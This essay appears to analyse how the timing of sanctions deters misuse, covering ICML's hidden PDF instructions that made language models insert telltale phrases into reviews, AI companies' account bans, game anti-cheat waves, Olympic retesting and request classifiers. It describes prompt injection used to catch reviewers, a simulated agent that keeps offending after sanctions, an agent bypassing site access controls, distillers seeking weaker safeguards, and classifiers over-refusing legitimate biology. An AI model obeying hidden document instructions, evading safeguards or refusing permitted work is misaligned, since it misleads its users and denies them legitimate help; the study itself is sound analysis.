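Organisers of scientific conferences can act against AI misuse before the reward arrives. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did this in 2026 with reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Many authors who submit a paper to ICML must review other people's papers in return, so many of these reviewers had their own submissions at stake. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference caught reviewers who broke the agreement.

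The organisers put invisible text in the PDF of every submitted paper, instructing any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A reviewer who fed the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the form would submit both phrases. People then checked every match in case a reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden text. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews at 0.0001.

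They found 795 such reviews by 506 people. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the promise. It also removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. ICML announced this on 18 March, while reviewing was still under way, so the authors did not yet know whether their papers would otherwise have been accepted.

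The 795 reviews made up about 1 per cent of the total, but the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI for some tasks. The rate must have been higher among those who had promised not to use it. Users could also escape the trap by rewriting the chatbot's text or removing the instruction.

Careless users were very likely to be detected. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas Reading's markers noticed 6 per cent of AI answers. The method was public for almost the entire review period. Hundreds of machine-learning researchers were caught anyway, presumably because they had not heard of it or did not think it applied to them. Others may have heard about it and written their own reviews, or hidden their AI use better. ICML cannot tell how many, because it has no comparable count from a year without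 the hidden instruction.

The penalty also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong. ICML could argue that everyone knew the terms, since its *Peer-review Ethics* states that reviewers who neglect their duties or break the AI policy may lose all the papers on which they are an author. Shared punishment gives co-authors a reason to monitor each other, which may deter more than penalising the reviewer alone, but it is hard on a doctoral student whose supervisor broke the rules. Agarwal and colleagues say that some reviewers wrote to admit the violation and accept the outcome, but do not judge the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

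An invented reference is the easiest violation to prove in a paper, because anyone can check whether the cited work exists. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, announced that it would reject 2026 submissions with extensive undisclosed use of language models, and warned that careless use often leads to invented references. ICLR allows authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclose it, but holds them responsible for what it produces.

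In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, warned authors that they risk a one-year ban if a submission contains obvious signs of unchecked AI output. These signs include invented references, leftover chatbot instructions, or a model-generated note to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the policy, according to The Next Web. The server's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", CERN Courier (2026) reports.

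A late check can be as conclusive as an early one, because a reference that does not exist today will not exist in three years, and the author cannot correct the original file without leaving a trace. This should help deterrence even if arXiv is slow, but arXiv may not check enough papers. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

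It is too early to say whether authors have changed their behaviour. A fall in invented references would be hard to interpret, because authors could be writing their own papers, checking the chatbot's references before uploading, or using a model that invents fewer. Any of these changes would benefit readers, but only the first would mean that researchers are relying less on AI.

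## What AI companies' reports show about bans and their timing

A university that discovers AI misuse late still knows which student to punish, but an AI company often knows only the account, and its main penalty is to close it. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, or about 7,900 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). AI companies also publish case studies of serious misuse, but these seldom include the dates needed to tell how long the offender was active before the ban.

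### From a flag to a ban

Enforcement after the fact deals with misuse that the model did not refuse and no filter blocked. It often begins when software flags an account. One flag may mean little. Anthropic describes a Russian procurement manager who was evading trade controls with requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches that each looked mundane. Investigators therefore examine the activity as a whole, look for other accounts run by the same people and try to identify those people. The company then bans the accounts and adjusts its detection software to recognize the group's habits. It may also inform the authorities or other companies.

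Some investigations start with a tip. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began investigating a Cambodian fraud network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to someone who was using Claude to write batches of fake grassroots tweets about Kenyan politics. In such cases, the enforcement lag includes the time it took another organisation to notice the problem and report it.

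Misusers can usually keep working while investigators connect their accounts. Anthropic accepts some of this delay when it investigates networks that resell access to Claude. It tries to trace the accounts to one organisation and act against them together, instead of banning each account separately.

AI companies can also see some misuse earlier than a social network can, because people use the model to prepare it. Propagandists use Claude to plan campaigns, choose targets and write posts before anyone else sees the result. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its more intrusive later stages on real targets. A ban after several weeks can still come before the user benefits from a project that takes months, but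 it comes far too late to prevent a data theft that takes a few hours.

### What the ban and appeal figures leave out

Banned Claude users filed about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans. That is roughly four appeals for every hundred bans, and one successful appeal in thirty. (Some of the appeals may concern bans from before July.)

Mistakes could be more common than the low number of reversals suggests. If 1 per cent of the bans were wrong, that would be 14,500 mistakes, and the 1,700 reversals would have corrected only about one in eight. A wrongly banned user may not bother to appeal, especially if it is easy to switch to a rival service. A fraudster with spare accounts has even less reason to appeal. To estimate the error rate, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

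The number of bans is also weak evidence of how certain punishment is, because nobody knows how many accounts broke the rules without being caught. Each banned account is counted separately, even if one person held several, and one propagandist in Bangladesh used 29. The number also covers every kind of violation, including use of Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

Case studies cover a tiny and unusual part of this activity. OpenAI reported on just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025 (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as notable and novel, not typical. An account that Anthropic closes on its first day gives the company little to report, so the published cases probably took longer to ban than average.

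### The dates that companies publish

The table lists cases with at least some dates. The campaign against a Japanese politician comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and the rest come from Anthropic. Where Anthropic gives no date for a ban, the table uses the period its report covers, December 2025 to August 2026.

| Case | Start | Detection | Ban | Known activity before the ban |
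|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions by a lone activist | Spring 2026 | Not given | By August 2026 | Access to at least 14 organisations; 12 to 26 GB of data stolen |
| Dating-app fraud | Not given | Not given | By August 2026 | At least 25,000 people drawn into chats in two weeks of April |
| Network of fake news sites | Mid-2025 | Possibly 11 September 2025 | December 2025 or later | At least 8,913 articles, with few real readers |
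| Campaign against a Japanese politician | Mid-October 2025 | Not given | By 25 February 2026 | Campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help |
| Copying of Claude by Alibaba | By May 2026 | Not given | By August 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July |
| Software for attack drones | Mid-May 2026 | Not given | By August 2026 | Code tested in simulation and loaded onto circuit boards |
| Covert access to Claude for virologists | Not given | May 2026 | May 2026 | Service built for dozens of researchers |
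| Surveillance platform | Not given | Not given | June 2026 | Pilot version built |

Of the 42 case studies in Anthropic's report, 38 do not give even the month of the ban. None gives dates for all three of the start of the misuse, its detection and the ban, so readers cannot calculate the full enforcement lag for any of them. At least six of OpenAI's seven cases from February 2026 also have no ban date, and neither do the two Chinese propaganda campaigns in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI dates its ban on the Cambodian fraud network only to "earlier this year". Exact dates might help offenders work out how they were detected, but a yearly median lag for each type of misuse would hardly help them.

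A few cases allow rough limits on how long an account stayed open after misuse. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the same campaign. OpenAI announced its findings in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* on 25 February 2026, so the account stayed open for between about two and 19 weeks after the refused request. One advantage of leaving it open was that OpenAI learned from the progress report that the campaign had gone ahead.

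The drone developers started in mid-May 2026 and lost their accounts by the end of August, so they had access for at most 15 weeks. The fake news network had access for longer. On 11 September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination on that day, but the date may refer only to the articles. If the ban came in December or later, the operator kept access for at least 11 weeks after the articles appeared. Anthropic still considers this early, because the sites had not yet attracted a real audience.

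### Rewards that survive a ban

The dating-app studio charged its users for extra messages, and Claude played most of the people they were writing to. The studio could therefore earn more money each day it avoided a ban. So could the operators of a Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI reported in February, which probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Stopping such a scam two weeks sooner could spare a hundred people or more, provided the scammers could not continue with another model.

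The benefit of copying a model also builds up gradually. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing it secretly with Claude. Alibaba ran the largest operation and used the answers to train its Qwen models. Over three months, it collected an average of about 1.6 million exchanges a day, with a peak of nearly 3 million.

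A faster ban would have left Alibaba with fewer answers, but its model might not have been much worse. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. If so, Alibaba may have had most of what it wanted long before July. The answers it had saved also remained useful after the ban.

Sometimes the misuser needs the AI company's model only during development. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on local computers with a different model. The Bangladeshi propagandist wrote a program that could schedule videos a month ahead. Any videos already scheduled could still appear after the ban unless the video platform intervened.

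A ban in these cases prevents further work, such as repairs and new versions, which can matter a great deal. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets carried out a test launch that apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic's ban took away that help, although the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

### Banned users who come back

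Several of the groups in these reports regained access or moved to another company's model. The operator of the covert service for virologists regained access within days of the ban in May 2026. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of the accounts Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. In October 2025, OpenAI described a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban and also appeared to use other companies' models.

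These groups probably held spare accounts before they lost the first ones, so even a very fast ban might have interrupted them only briefly. Whether such a ban also made their work unprofitable depends on the break-even lag, which nobody can calculate from these reports because they omit the cost of replacement accounts.

The reports can't show how common such returns are. Users who give up after a ban leave no further activity to investigate, so case studies are more likely to feature those who return. Returning users can also escape notice if they change their habits enough. Anthropic could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of banned users for signs of return at fixed intervals, although it would still miss those who had moved to a rival.

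Zhipu, another of the Chinese companies, gave up on copying the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. They evidently switched because of the quality of the answers, not because they feared punishment. If Anthropic had looked only at Fable, the copying would have appeared to stop.

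Sharing information between companies makes this kind of move harder. A warning can help the second company detect the group sooner, since its investigators don't have to discover it on their own. But warnings don't help with models that people download and run on their own computers.

### Why the 832 banned accounts do not measure deterrence

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is Anthropic's largest published analysis of banned hackers. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. This increase does not necessarily mean that bans are failing.

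The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to a public catalogue of hacking techniques. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. The higher scores came from users asking for less help with writing malware and phishing messages, and more help with tasks inside a network they had already entered, such as finding accounts and extracting data.

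Every account in the study belonged to someone the threat of a ban had not deterred. The study does not include people who considered using Claude for hacking but decided against it, or people who were never caught. It also does not follow users after their bans. The study therefore has no direct evidence of either general or specific deterrence.

The reported rise in risk could have several causes, so it reveals little by itself. Suppose, for example, that in the first half of the year there are 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk offenders, and Anthropic catches 40 per cent of the low-risk offenders and 20 per cent of the higher-risk ones. The table shows three changes that would each produce the reported rise.

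| | Low-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 400 | 200 | 33% |
| Second half, if Anthropic catches 51% of higher-risk offenders | 400 | 510 | 56% |
| Second half, if 600 low-risk offenders give up | 160 | 200 | 56% |
| Second half, if higher-risk offenders increase to 2,550 | 400 | 510 | 56% |

If Anthropic simply got better at catching serious offenders, nobody's behaviour changed. If casual offenders gave up because they feared a ban, deterrence worked. If serious offenders became more numerous, deterrence may have failed or been outweighed by other factors, such as more capable models. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They cite the growing demand for help with work inside networks as a sign of real change, but better detection of that kind of work would produce the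 same pattern.

Another difficulty is that Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, which favours users who had time to do a lot before the ban. The score also includes harm already done, so a hacker whom Anthropic stops on the first day may score lower than an equally dangerous one stopped after a month. If bans became slower during the year, that alone could have raised the scores. Guru and colleagues do not report how long each account was active.

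Anthropic has since used the findings to improve its detection of the riskiest users. Next year's banned accounts may therefore look more dangerous still, even if hackers behave as before.

### Sanctions on an AI agent

Misuse increasingly involves AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which raises the question of whether sanctions can deter the agents themselves. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested this in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model but each with its own personality profile. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate and rob each other or set fire to buildings. Each had one turn per simulated hour.

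In the most relevant experiment, a victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere in a simulated town, and the offender was penalised at once if the report was proven. Under one set of rules, the chance of proof matched the share of similar crimes that lead to legal action in New South Wales, from 6.5 per cent for arson to 48.6 per cent for intimidation. Under the other, a tamper-proof record of every action proved any accurate report. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran the simulation five times under each set of rules, and each run covered two simulated days.

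One agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour, or one turn. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime, and seven of those came just before the simulation ended. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty.

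The agents' crimes do not show that sanctions cannot influence AI agents, because the expected penalty for intimidation was less than the gain. The researchers roughly calculated that an act of intimidation earned 80 points of Influence, which determined an agent's pay, and that a proven report led to a loss of 210. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 69 points. A rational criminal in Gary Becker's model would also have continued. A penalty of 250 points would have made intimidation unprofitable, but whether Anchor would then have stopped is unknown.

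The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. General deterrence may explain the difference, but under the stricter rules the agents were also told in their prompt that a reported crime was always proven, and that statement alone may have caused it. Five runs is also a small sample given how much the number of crimes varied between them.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues used only one model and cast one agent as a troublemaker. They also helped design the record system they tested, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data. The experiment did not vary the delay before a sanction, but it does show that an immediate penalty can be useless against an agent whose instructions give it no reason to avoid it.

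### When software acts and a person collects

Unlike Anchor in the simulation, AI systems used for real misuse usually have a person behind them who can lose money or rewrite their instructions. Anthropic found that even in highly automated hacking operations, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. The prospect of a sanction could change what people do at those points, but once the software is running, it may commit thousands of violations without anyone making a new decision.

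The enforcement lag continues until an agent's owner notices the ban, even if the agent has already received an error message. One Chinese espionage group had agents that kept collecting information and searching for security flaws while their owners were away. If Anthropic had cut off such an agent on a Friday evening, the agent would have stopped at once, but its owners might not have noticed until Monday, and the ban could not have deterred them before then.

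Delegating a task can also change the effect of present bias. A student who has to set up an agent a week before a deadline decides before the temptation is strongest, so a late punishment should deter them more than it would on the last evening. For a fraudster, though, automation reduces the work in each attempt while the possible reward stays the same. Anthropic expects that targets that were once too much trouble will become worthwhile, so a penalty that used to be sufficient may no longer deter fraudsters.

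Sometimes an AI agent commits a violation its owner never wanted. For example, an agent told to collect prices might get around a website's access controls because that is the quickest way to finish. The threat of a ban can still be useful if it makes the owner supervise the agent more closely. But to correct the agent's instructions, the owner needs to know what the agent did.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues argue that courts, contracts and liability can still be used against the organisations that run agents, even where sanctions on the agents fail. These are slower than a ban, but they can reach someone who has more to lose than an account. Researchers could test the idea in the simulated town by giving each agent a human owner who loses real money every time the agent is sanctioned and can rewrite its profile.

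## Sanctions delayed on purpose in games and sport

When an AI company bans an account, the owner learns that something in the account's activity gave it away. Online game companies have had the same problem with cheating software for years. Some let known cheaters play on for a while before banning them, often in a wave with thousands of others.

### Why game companies wait

Cheating software for a shooting game might aim the player's gun. If the game blocks a cheat as soon as it recognises it, the cheat's developer can change the program and see at once whether the change worked. A delayed and less obvious response makes each attempt take longer. In *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, Koskinas, who works on Riot Games' anti-cheat software, Vanguard, argues that Riot therefore has to let some cheaters back into its game Valorant. He says the company would otherwise quickly run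 out of tricks.

Blizzard, which makes the shooting game Overwatch, does not announce when it has learned to detect a cheat, because it would rather catch cheaters off guard. In a forum statement about five years after the game's release, it said it routinely issues around 1,000 bans a week. Its occasional ban waves usually target tens of thousands of accounts, and the wave on the day of the statement hit more than 10,000.

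A large wave of bans does not prove that a company delayed them. *Valve bans over 90,000 Steam accounts in one week* (Kerr, 2018) reports that Valve, which runs the Steam game store, banned 61,490 accounts in 24 hours in July 2018. TechSpot put the normal daily figure at between 1,000 and 2,000, and thought Valve had probably just identified a new cheat. Blizzard also links its waves to new detection criteria. If that fully explains the waves, neither company could have banned those players earlier. Valve describes an automated system that recognises known cheats, and mentions no deliberate delay. Of the three companies, only Riot clearly says that it waits on purpose.

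### What the waiting costs

Suppose the users of one cheat spoil 1,000 matches a day when nobody bans them. The cheat's maker has to try five changes to find out what the game company detects, and the company then needs 60 days to develop a new detection method. The old method lasts five days if bans follow within a day, and 50 days if they follow after ten days.

| Policy | Old method lasts | Spoiled matches a day while it lasts | Average per day, including the 60 days without a method |
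|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at once | 5 days | 0 | 923 |
| Wait 10 days, and late bans halve cheating | 50 days | 500 | 773 |
| Wait 10 days, and banned players return immediately | 50 days | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Waiting helps here only if the late bans still cut cheating by at least 17 per cent while the method lasts. That depends largely on how much a banned player has to spend to replace the account. South Korea requires a national identity number for online gaming, so a banned cheater there has to buy a new identity, and Koskinas finds that this makes bans last longer. In most other countries, a determined cheater eventually gets back into Valorant, which is free. Many of Valve's games are not free, so a banned player has to buy the game again.

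Riot does not seem to wait long in most cases. The median cheater completed six games before a ban in 2024, which was the company's second-fastest year. Koskinas also mentions a monthly ban wave, but with a median of six games Riot probably doesn't save most of its bans for it. (The median covers only cheaters whom Riot eventually caught.)

There is little evidence on what ban waves achieve. The closest is accidental, from a holiday break that stopped Riot from releasing new detections. The share of ranked matches with a cheater rose, briefly reaching about 10 per cent in Brazil, then fell below 1 per cent worldwide once updates resumed. Because each match has ten players, even the Brazilian peak could mean that only about one player in a hundred was cheating. The rise shows how quickly cheating can grow when enforcement weakens, but it doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because the break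 also made detection less certain and players have more free time over the holidays. A fair test would compare waves with prompt bans for the same cheat, and none of the three companies has reported one.

Prices could also show whether enforcement hurts the sellers. Koskinas says cheaters in North America have moved to hardware that can cost more than $1,000, which suggests that cheaper methods no longer work well there. But a single price doesn't show what happened after a ban wave.

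Prompt bans also have a drawback. Cheaters who expect to lose an account within a few games have started cheating as hard as they can before the ban, which Koskinas calls "ragehacking". A scammer who expects a ban tomorrow might send every message today. If so, halving the enforcement lag would prevent less than half of the harm.

Delaying sanctions harms honest players. Riot has tried to reduce the harm by returning the ranking points that people lost in matches against a cheater. This makes up for only part of what they lost, and few victims of AI misuse could get even that much, because a company can't restore a victim's savings or privacy as it can restore points in its own game.

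Ban waves can also multiply mistakes. Valve's bans are permanent and its support staff cannot lift them, but the company removes bans it finds were wrong. It did so for a small number of Counter-Strike 2 players in December 2025. A month later, many more players complained of wrongful bans after a new wave, according to PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026). Some of them may have been cheating. If a company bans a few accounts first, appeals from those players can expose a faulty detector before it affects thousands of people, whereas in a wave everyone loses their account before the first appeal arrives.

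### Stored doping samples

In Olympic sport, the delay gives scientists time to improve the tests. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has kept athletes' samples since the 2004 Games in Athens (IOC, *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*). At first, it could retest them for eight years. The limit is now ten years for samples collected since 2015 (International Testing Agency, *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012*, 2022).

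The retests caught many athletes who had passed the first time. Of about 4,800 samples from Beijing in 2008, the IOC retested 1,053 and found 65 violations. It also retested 2,727 samples from London in 2012 and found 73 violations, mostly for steroids that a newer test could detect for longer after use. The IOC withdrew 31 London medals.

The IOC, and later the International Testing Agency, which took over the programme, chose samples from higher-risk athletes and sports, so these rates are a poor measure of how common doping was. Later retests also found cases at a lower rate. By November 2017, 584 London samples had led to 44 cases, and a separate check of Russian athletes had led to five more, according to the IOC (2017). The roughly 2,100 samples retested after that added about two dozen.

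Olympic medallists who dope are now usually caught late. In *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results*, Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues counted 134 medal-winning performances between 1968 and 2012 that were affected by doping violations. Officials identified only 26 per cent of the violations at the time of the Games and 57 per cent through retests. When a retest led to the loss of a medal, the announcement came an average of 6.8 years after the Games. Some cases take longer. In October 2026, the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov* reported a disqualification from the 2016 Games in Rio.

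An athlete competes under one name, and the IOC can take a medal back, so a penalty after seven years can still hurt them. But a ban may mean nothing to an athlete who has retired by then. Nobody can redistribute the money the athlete may have earned from the medal, and the rightful winner has missed the ceremony. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues mention an athlete who reportedly received a gold medal nine years late in an airport food court.

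### Do stored samples deter athletes?

Twenty-eight London medallists failed retests, although athletes had known since 2004 that the IOC was keeping samples. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues cite authors who conclude from this that storing samples has only a limited deterrent effect. However, a list of failed retests, like Anthropic's list of banned hackers, leaves out everyone the threat deterred.

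London also came too early to show whether retesting deters doping. Before those Games, retests had caught only a handful of athletes, and most of the Beijing cases came in 2016. Weightlifters had stopped taking steroids early enough to pass the tests of the day, but later tests caught 61 of them, according to *Doping practices in international weightlifting*. Athletes at the Tokyo Games in 2021 had seen retests catch others, and the testing agency can recheck their samples until 2031. Fewer positives from Tokyo would be better evidence of deterrence, unless athletes have switched to drugs that the new tests miss.

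Athletes think that retests deter doping moderately well. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* (Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 2018) asked 146 leading German cyclists and track and field athletes to rate measures against doping from 1 to 5. More retesting scored 3.73, fourth of the twelve measures that both groups rated. Better tests came first with 4.29, followed by longer bans with 4.01. The athletes answered in spring 2015 or spring 2016, before the IOC had announced most of the Beijing and London cases, so they might rate retests higher now. *To dope or not to dope* reports a survey of 645 elite athletes in which the strongest deterrents included legal and social sanctions and side effects.

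Westmattelmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which athletes considered a later retest half as strong a deterrent as getting caught soon after giving the sample. If they had a delay of 6.8 years in mind, and delay alone explained the difference, their annual discount factor would be about 0.90. That would make them considerably more patient than the pardoned Italian prisoners, but they may also have doubted that anyone would retest their sample.

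Storing athletes' samples for longer makes detection more likely but punishment slower. Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, simulated this trade-off and found that the greater chance of detection deterred doping more than the delay encouraged it. But in the equation they fitted to the results, quadrupling storage from two periods to eight reduces the share of athletes who dope by only about 0.9 percentage points. The simulation assumes that tests improve steadily and that many athletes weigh up the pros and cons of doping, so it can't show how real athletes respond.

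### Waiting before banning AI accounts

Some people who misuse AI can learn from bans, as the makers of game cheats do. A group that resells access to a model, for example, can use what it learns from each ban to adapt the service for its other customers. Anthropic traces such a network before acting against all of its accounts. This resembles a ban wave, although Anthropic's stated reason is to find the whole organisation rather than to protect a detection method.

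Delaying a sanction is much harder to justify when the misuse has direct victims. A cheater who keeps playing for another day spoils a few matches for other players, while a romance scammer could take someone's savings in that time. A company could leave the account open and refuse only the harmful requests, but the misuser would learn from the refusals what the company recognises, much as cheaters do when a cheat is blocked.

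A company can keep its methods secret and still let people know that it checks. The IOC publishes the results of its retests but not its plans for choosing samples, reasoning that unpredictable testing deters more. An AI company could publish the number of delayed bans it issues without explaining how it found the users.

### Rechecking essays and logs

A university can keep essays and check them again every year as detectors improve, at almost no cost. Retesting urine is harder because samples run out, so the IOC tries not to use one up before a worthwhile new test exists.

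Frequent rechecks would put more honest students at risk of false accusation, though. If the errors are independent, ten yearly checks that each wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of honest essays produce about as many false alarms as one check that flags 1 per cent. In practice the errors would probably overlap, so the total would be lower, but a single recheck with the best available detector would still be safer. A positive result would also be weaker evidence than a failed doping test, because a laboratory can identify traces of a particular drug, while a detector usually only estimates the probability that AI wrote a text.

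An announced recheck can deter a student only if the student believes that it will happen and that the later detector will be better. The first proven cases would strengthen that belief, as would a published date, since the students in Trento were more honest when they had to come back for an audit. The university also has to keep the original file and a record of who submitted it and what the course allowed. The student must also still have something to lose, such as a degree that the university can revoke.

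Choosing which essays to recheck is also difficult. Westmattelmann and colleagues describe theoretical work by Goetsch and Salzmann in which coordinated retesting deters more than random retesting. Sports officials can concentrate on weightlifting, but a university that concentrated on students with unusual writing might mostly recheck people who write in a second language. A random sample would be fairer, even if it caught fewer cheaters.

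AI companies could recheck stored conversations in the same way. A late finding of misuse might matter to a business that uses a model under its own name and could lose a contract, but it would hardly matter to fraudsters who abandoned their account years ago. The old conversations might still help investigators recognise their newer accounts.

### Privacy and legal certainty

Stored conversations can include medical questions, business secrets and other people's personal details. If a company kept them for ten years to catch a few more misusers, all its other users would face a greater risk of leaks. Athletes live with intrusive checks, such as having to report where they will be every day. In one study that Westmattelmann and colleagues cite, 22 per cent said this made them feel under suspicion. But most chatbot users have not agreed to anything like the rules of elite sport, and they might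 stop asking sensitive questions if they knew that somebody could review those questions years later.

Long storage also leaves results unsettled. Critics of Olympic retests complain that neither athletes nor spectators know who has really won until the retesting period ends. A degree would be provisional in the same way if the university might recheck the student's essays for a decade, and the graduate would meanwhile be using it to find a job or qualify for a profession. By the time of a recheck, an innocent graduate might no longer have the drafts that could prove who wrote an essay.

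A time limit reduces this problem, and so does judging old work only by the rules of its time. The London retests looked for substances that were already banned in 2012. A university would likewise have to apply the AI rules in force when the work was submitted, even if the course banned chatbots the next year.

Rechecks can also help people who were wrongly punished, if the evidence survives. *Why drug cheats are still being caught* (The Conversation, 2019) reports that anti-doping laboratories destroy the samples from proven cases, and argues for keeping them for ten years so that athletes can challenge a sanction with better tests. Universities could keep disputed essays for the same reason, since a newer detector might support an appeal by a student who failed in 2023 largely because of an older detector's score.

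## Checking before the reward, or paying after the check

A university that rechecks old essays catches more cheaters, but by then the students have had their grades for years. An institution can avoid this by checking before anyone benefits from misuse, or by delaying the reward until it has had time to check.

Either design can prevent misuse without deterring anyone. If a filter blocks a request for malware, the requester may be just as willing to attack somebody and may already be trying another model. Some people give up because they expect to gain nothing, which strategists call *deterrence by denial*. Detecting this effect requires counting attempts, because blocking reduces the number of completed acts whether or not anyone is deterred.

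### A prompt before posting

In early 2021, Twitter ran a six-week experiment that counted attempts to post offensive replies. Its software checked English-language replies as users sent them. If a reply looked offensive, a prompt asked the user to review it, and the user could still send it, edit it or delete it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports the results for 219,052 users who wrote at least one such reply. Half of them, chosen at random, never saw the prompt. All three researchers worked at Twitter at the time.

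Users sent 69 per cent of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22 per cent and cancelled 9 per cent. The revisions were often trivial. Of 100 revised replies that the researchers compared with the originals, 37 had become less offensive and 3 more so, while 18 merely disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. People in the prompted group sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies, 6.4 per cent fewer than the average of 6.2 in the other group.

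The prompt also affected what people wrote later. In the prompted group, 4.3 per cent fewer users wrote a second offensive reply, whether or not they sent it, and 12.9 per cent fewer wrote a fifth. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about three-quarters of the overall reduction came from replies that users cancelled or cleaned up at the prompt, and a quarter from replies they never wrote.

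The message threatened no penalty, so fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation. Prompted users may have become more careful. They may also have had fewer arguments, since the answers they received were slightly less offensive too. Or they may have learned to disguise swear words from the start, in ways that the software counting offensive replies could have missed. The prompt became less effective with repetition, as users cancelled 11 per cent of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one.

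Honest users lost little. In a check before the experiment, reviewers thought only 5 per cent of the flagged replies were not toxic, and users who saw the prompt wrote as many replies in total as those who didn't. An AI company could use a similar prompt when a student asks for a complete essay, or when somebody uploads a classmate's photo to an image generator. Like the plagiarism tutorial, it might help people who act thoughtlessly or don't know the rule, but a fraudster would dismiss it.

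### Blocking a request as it is made

AI companies can also stop a request before the user gets an answer. The model may refuse, or a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, may block it. The misuser then faces a consequence within seconds and gets no reward, at least from that model.

Deciding how much to block is hard. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. It expected this to frustrate honest users, but the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, and in its tests about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. That drop came from the change in the classifier, so it cannot be used to judge whether anyone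 had become more cautious.

The error rate for honest users depends on which users one counts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a system that refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Both figures are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or malware. If one request in 1,000 came from a professional biologist, and a filter refused 40 per cent of those requests and nothing else, it would refuse only 0.04 per cent of all traffic, but the biologists could hardly work with it.

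Tests on specialist work do find high refusal rates. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. One legitimate task, which resembles work on antivenom, was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein, and only the attached sequence file revealed that it was a toxin.

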